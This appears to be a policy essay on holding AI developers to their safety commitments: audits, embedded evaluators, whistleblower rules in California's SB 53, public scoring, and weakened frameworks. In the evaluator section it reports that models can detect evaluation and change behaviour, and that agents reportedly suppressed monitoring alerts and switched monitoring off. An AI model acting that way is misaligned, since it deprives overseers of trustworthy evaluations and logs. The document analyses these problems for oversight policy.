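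An auditor periodically checks whether a company follows its procedures. The Cato Institute says audits can find flaws before anyone gets hurt and, after an accident, help a court tell recklessness from bad luck. The accord requires each signatory to bring in an auditor. California's legislators removed audits from SB 53, though Wiener predicted that they might return under the next governor. Illinois has adopted an audit law. Some members of Congress want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

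When a company chooses and pays its auditor, it can shop around, and the auditor has a reason to be lenient to keep the client. The Cato Institute, though, counts the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids a slow system of government licences. Having someone else assign the auditor, or forbidding the company to dismiss it early, would make leniency less likely without requiring the government to do the audit. Another problem is that a clean report could shield a company after an accident, as membership of Responsible Care did for chemical companies.

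Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer periods, so they could notice things an annual audit would miss, such as Larkfield handing over an unfinished model three days before launch. OpenAI has let outside organisations begin this kind of work, and Anthropic has committed to it.

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on it even more than auditors do. The company controls their access, can end the arrangement, and may have to approve what they publish. After months alongside its staff, they may also come to share its views. An arrangement is much stronger if the evaluators can publish their conclusions without approval and report a serious danger to a regulator. Short and Toffel found that close monitoring by regulators helps facilities follow through on their commitments, which gives some reason for optimism, but those regulators' inspectors didn't need the facilities'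 permission to enter.

People who evaluate AI models face a difficulty that factory inspectors don't. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this. The records may be unreliable too. According to California's complaint, reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI discovered agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If so, an evaluator who finds nothing wrong in the logs would have to ask whether an agent had altered them.

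This weakens the evidence from outside checks, but the checks still have some use. Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed some of the 2026 break-ins only after independent researchers discovered them. An evaluator can also check things that don't depend on the model's honesty, such as whether a test environment is connected to the internet.

### Staff who report and outsiders who score

Employees can often see a broken promise before anyone else. SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or misleading safety statements, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Employees can sue if they suffer retaliation, although private citizens can't sue a developer for breaking its safety framework.

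Unfortunately, lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protection, even though companies often hire them to test models and they may be the first to learn that a test was rushed. The trade associations objected that existing law already protected whistleblowers and that employees would disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. The worry about disagreement is reasonable for vague dangers but less so for specific promises, because an employee can report that testers got three days instead of ten without judging how dangerous the model is.

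Staff can report only what they notice. If OpenAI did learn of the July attack from its victim, no whistleblower could have warned anyone during the attack, though someone might have reported the weak isolation that allowed it.

Public scoring puts pressure on companies without requiring anyone to risk a job. Its main problem has been that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had skipped a test or just hadn't published the results. SB 53 partly solves this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and how far outsiders took part. If a developer redacts a document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A developer's failure to disclose any of these items is now possible evidence of a violation.

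Scores would be better evidence of whether commitments last if the same people asked the same questions every year. Scores alone would still put little pressure on companies, and the missed emissions targets show that a bad result can have few consequences for a company. A score would matter more if a large customer, an insurer or a government refused to deal with companies below a certain level. Companies would then put more effort into raising their scores, but perhaps not into the safety work the scores are supposed to measure.

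### Do enforceable promises become smaller ones?

All these remedies increase the consequences of breaking a promise, and a company can avoid those consequences by promising less. Deception law makes this especially easy, because a developer that says nothing about how it tests its models has made no false statement about it. SB 53 at least requires a company to write something on each topic, but the company can meet that requirement with statements that commit it to very little.

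The law doesn't seem to have caused a rush to weaken frameworks, since weakenings became slightly less common in Zhu's data after it took effect. But comparing revisions can't show whether the law made first frameworks weaker. A developer writing its first framework under threat of a fine can leave out the ambitious parts, and there is no earlier version to compare it with.

Companies may also put their legally binding commitments and their voluntary ones in separate documents. OpenAI, for instance, has one framework for complying with the new laws and an older one that, it says, goes beyond them. If a court treated only the newer document as the legal framework, OpenAI could break a promise in the older one without violating SB 53's duty to comply, though it could still face a claim that the promise misled people. Separate documents can let a company keep an ambitious promise it would otherwise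 have deleted, but readers need to know which document they are relying on.

Lawmakers can make it less risky to promise a lot. SB 53 already exempts misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake about a model's risks isn't an offence. It doesn't exempt a failure to follow the framework. The trade associations wanted companies to have 60 days to correct mistakes, which might encourage companies to write more specific rules. That would make sense for a late report or a missing web page, but much less sense for a missed pre-release test, because nobody can correct that once the public has the model.

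In the model, companies have a good reason to sign even though they know they might be punished, because a company that refuses faces a careless rival and earns 30.8 instead of 51. Real companies usually don't suffer for promising less, because their competitors don't become more reckless in response and most customers never read the frameworks. Governments could change this by buying only from companies with strong commitments, or by inspecting the others more often.

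Legislators could also set a minimum. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without the law, companies could face growing incentives to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The law sets a minimum for disclosure but hardly any for safety, which is why Anthropic could weaken its own pause pledge five months later. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California recommended legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Such standards would apply however little a company had promised. But legislators would have to decide what the standards should be, and they could get them wrong, as the companies did in their first frameworks, and would be slower to correct them.
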